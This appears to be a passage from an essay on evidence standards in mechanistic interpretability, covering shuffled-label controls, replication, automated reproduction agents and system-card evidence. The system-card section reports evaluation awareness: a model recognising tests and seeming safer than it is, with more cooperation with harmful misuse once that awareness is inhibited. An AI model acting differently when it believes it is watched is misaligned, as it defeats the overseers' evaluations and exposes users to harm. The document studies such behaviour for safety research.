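They should also check whether the shuffled-label directions overlap with the refusal direction, as they may have in Eftekharizadeh's study. They can do this by removing any overlap from each shuffled-label direction and repeating the test with edits of equal size. If the average effect stays near 0.28, most of the original effect is generic. If it falls close to zero, the shuffled-label directions were probably working through the refusal direction, and the original claim looks much stronger.

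### Replication across seeds, prompts and models

A useful replication has to change some part of the original experiment. Barez and colleagues recommend varying the random seed, the method's settings and the wording of the prompts, and reporting the findings that fail to hold up as well as those that do.

Replication across separately trained networks may require aligning their activations first. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared small transformers of the same design, including nine versions of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations less accurately than predicting their average would have. After McCann used one batch of activations to fit a rotation between the two networks, the same SAE explained nearly as much variance as one trained on the second network.

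Two networks can represent similar things in different coordinates, so a refusal direction from one network doing nothing in another is weak evidence against the original claim. Researchers should first refit the direction in the second network, or align the two networks using data unrelated to refusal so that the alignment cannot create the result.

The usual comparison of SAEs did not reveal this problem. It compares the directions of their features, and 98% of features had a reasonably close match in the other network. If the networks' coordinates differ by a random rotation, there should be few matches. The features may have matched because the SAEs started from the same random values and moved little in training, as ordinary SAEs did for a while in another study. Similar directions did not mean that the SAE worked on the other network.

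Replication must also include data that was not used to develop the method. While choosing settings for Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh found that removing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero. On the questions kept for the final test, the estimate was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. Eftekharizadeh had fixed the method, the controls and the threshold in advance, and so could not choose a more favourable analysis after seeing this result.

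Other teams need the code, prompts, fitted directions and, where possible, the model. They can then change one choice at a time and see which changes make the result fail to hold. Teams that reuse the code also repeat any mistakes in it, so at least one replication team should write its own.

### Stated assumptions and continuous review

Some 2026 proposals concern how researchers report results. Lin and Liu borrow a norm from econometrics, where authors of a causal claim usually state the assumptions that it depends on. They ask interpretability researchers to:

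- state in the abstract whether a claim is causal
- name the strategy for singling out the cause
- list the assumptions
- test at least one of them
- explain how the conclusion would change if they failed

One assumption about the refusal direction is that removing it does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Researchers could test this by holding later components at their normal values, one group at a time. If the assumption fails, they can still say that removing the direction reduces refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. Lin and Liu point out that this approach did not end disputes in econometrics, but it at least let readers see which assumption to challenge.

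*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one. It also calls for uncertainty estimates, which would show whether an explanation still holds when the data or settings change.

Published papers are a poor place to record later findings about their claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly right. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers could add replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Guidelines would develop from what proved useful there and would remain open to revision.

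The most valuable part of the proposal may be a record of which claims depend on which others. When researchers found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits work, such a record could have flagged every paper that had relied on a link between tracing and editing. But the platform would need people to keep contributing, and Lan and colleagues do not yet have evidence that it would help researchers catch more errors than they already do through blogs and forums.

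### What automated reproduction measures

AI agents could make replication much less work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes and runs interpretability experiments. They asked it to test one claim from each of 16 recent papers, without giving it the papers or their code. They gave the same task to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and to an earlier system called AI Scientist.

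Human experts then scored the work on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower, and AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 lower. Results varied by subject, and Mechanist scored only 67.4% on papers about safety.

These numbers measure how reliably the systems ran the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The scoring also considered whether the system's conclusion matched the original paper or, if it did not, whether the system gave a plausible reason. This may favour agreement, because the system had already seen the claim it was testing. A better test would include some claims known to be false and count how many the system rejects.

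One of Mechanist's discoveries also shows that an automated experiment can leave an obvious rival explanation untested. The system studied prompts such as one saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, removing one attention head lowered accuracy on the person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34 but left accuracy on the fact at 0.71. Removing three other heads lowered accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.21 but raised accuracy on the belief to 1.00. Removing random heads had little effect.

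Wang and colleagues conclude that models have separate heads for their own beliefs and for other people's. Each removal damaged a different ability, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with random heads. But a simpler explanation also fits. The first head may copy an answer from the prompt, and the others may favour an answer from memory, whether or not anyone's belief is involved. Researchers could test this with prompts that mention Los Angeles but do not say that anyone believes the final is there.

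### Internal evidence in a system card

Developers already use internal evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) covers evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. This tendency had apparently made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result of an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its automated behavioural audits. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful operator instructions and with misuse, while other evaluations changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model may be more willing to take part in harmful misuse in deployment than it appears to be in tests.

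The small changes on other evaluations are some evidence against general damage to the model. Anthropic also checked whether the intervention had reached its target. According to Mowshowitz, it reduced verbalized awareness of being tested but had much less effect on unverbalized awareness. If so, the experiment removed only part of the awareness, and removing all of it might have a larger effect.

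Anthropic also offers a rival explanation, which is that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and may do the same with real users. Inhibiting the representation would then remove a safeguard that still works after release, and the increase in misbehaviour would not mean that the tests were too optimistic. Mowshowitz remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same representation on real misuse attempts. The rival explanation becomes more likely if the representation is as active there as in the audits, and Anthropic's worry becomes more serious if it is mostly inactive.

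A comparison with directions fitted to shuffled labels would test whether an edit of the same size and origin causes similar misbehaviour when it does not target evaluation awareness. Anthropic's cautious wording suits the evidence described here. A precise estimate of hidden misbehaviour would need that comparison and a test of the rival explanation.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used SAE features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The guide *White-Box Interpretability* explains that Anthropic identified causally important features through gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's effect from how the output responds to very small changes. Such estimates can be wrong for larger changes. McCann compared a simple gradient estimate with the effect of removing each layer of Pythia-70m and found a correlation of 0.05. Removing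 a whole layer is a much larger change than removing one feature, so the estimates for Mythos Preview may be far more accurate. Direct interventions on a sample of features would show how accurate they are.

Outside reviewers can do only part of this work. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are but does not test the models. Developers could make such reviews more useful by publishing the effects of matched controls, the number of directions they tried and the prompts they used.

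### Cost, exploration and empty ritual

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the objection that stricter standards cost too much by pointing out that many null models need no retraining. Researchers can shuffle labels, rotate the activations at one layer or randomise a single block of layers, and some of these controls take no more compute than one run of the model. However, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation of a large model could be prohibitively expensive, especially if it includes studies with people.

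The number of null directions can be small too. With 20, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the refusal example, 20 shuffled-label directions would give an average effect with a standard error of

0.064 / √20 ≈ 0.014,

enough to estimate the 70% share to within about 7 percentage points, leaving aside uncertainty in the 0.40. The share is therefore cheap to estimate, and here it is more informative than the p-value. Training a large model several times from different seeds is a cost that few teams can meet, and for such models researchers may have to settle for tests on several checkpoints or on smaller relatives.

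Strict standards could also discourage exploratory work. If researchers had needed all seven checks before proposing that induction heads drive in-context learning, perhaps nobody would have looked for the evidence that later narrowed the claim. The original team graded its own evidence so readers could see how much to trust it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its framework to work that only generates hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set minimum requirements and leave the rest flexible.

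Researchers doing exploratory work should still report how many things they tried. If they test 20 useless directions independently at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The hardest objection to answer is that researchers will learn to pass the checks without learning anything from them. Lan and colleagues warn that completing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. McCann's study is an example. McCann set four numerical thresholds before analysing a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets, but within a single network, three of the four tests could hardly fail. One compared the network's weights with an explanation built from those same weights. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects, and McCann used a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity,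 apart from small numerical errors. The gradient method originally planned had given correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. With the replacement, the correlations rose above 0.999.

McCann acknowledges that these passes are trivial. The remaining test, which measured the network's behaviour, narrowly failed. When McCann predicted effects in one network and measured them in another, the tests could fail and did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. A threshold fixed in advance therefore protects against wishful analysis only if researchers also fix the measurement and can describe a realistic result that would fail. They can check this by running the test on an explanation they know to be wrong.

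### Lighter demands for exploratory claims

The demands should depend on what people will do with a claim. A paper that suggests where to look next can afford to be wrong more often than evidence that a model is safe to release. A reasonable division would be:

| | Exploratory claim | Claim that supports a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rival causes | List the obvious ones | Test every one that could change the decision |
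| Controls | One cheap null, such as shuffled labels | A null model, matched edits and spared correlates |
| Setting | Any, if stated | The model version and kinds of prompt that the decision covers |
| Thresholds | Optional | Fixed in advance, together with the measurement |
| Replication | Share code and report the number of attempts | A separate team with access to the model |
| Wording | "Candidate" or "associated with" | Causal, but limited to the conditions tested |

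The evidence needed also depends on the decision it supports. If the refusal direction becomes weaker in a new version of the chatbot, that may be reason enough to delay release and run more tests, even if the researchers have completed only the first few checks, because a false alarm wastes some time. If a developer instead wants to release the chatbot because the direction is as strong as before, a mistake could expose users to harm. The developer should then have to show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use and that a drop in its activity reliably predicts failed refusals, including under jailbreaks that were not used to find the direction.
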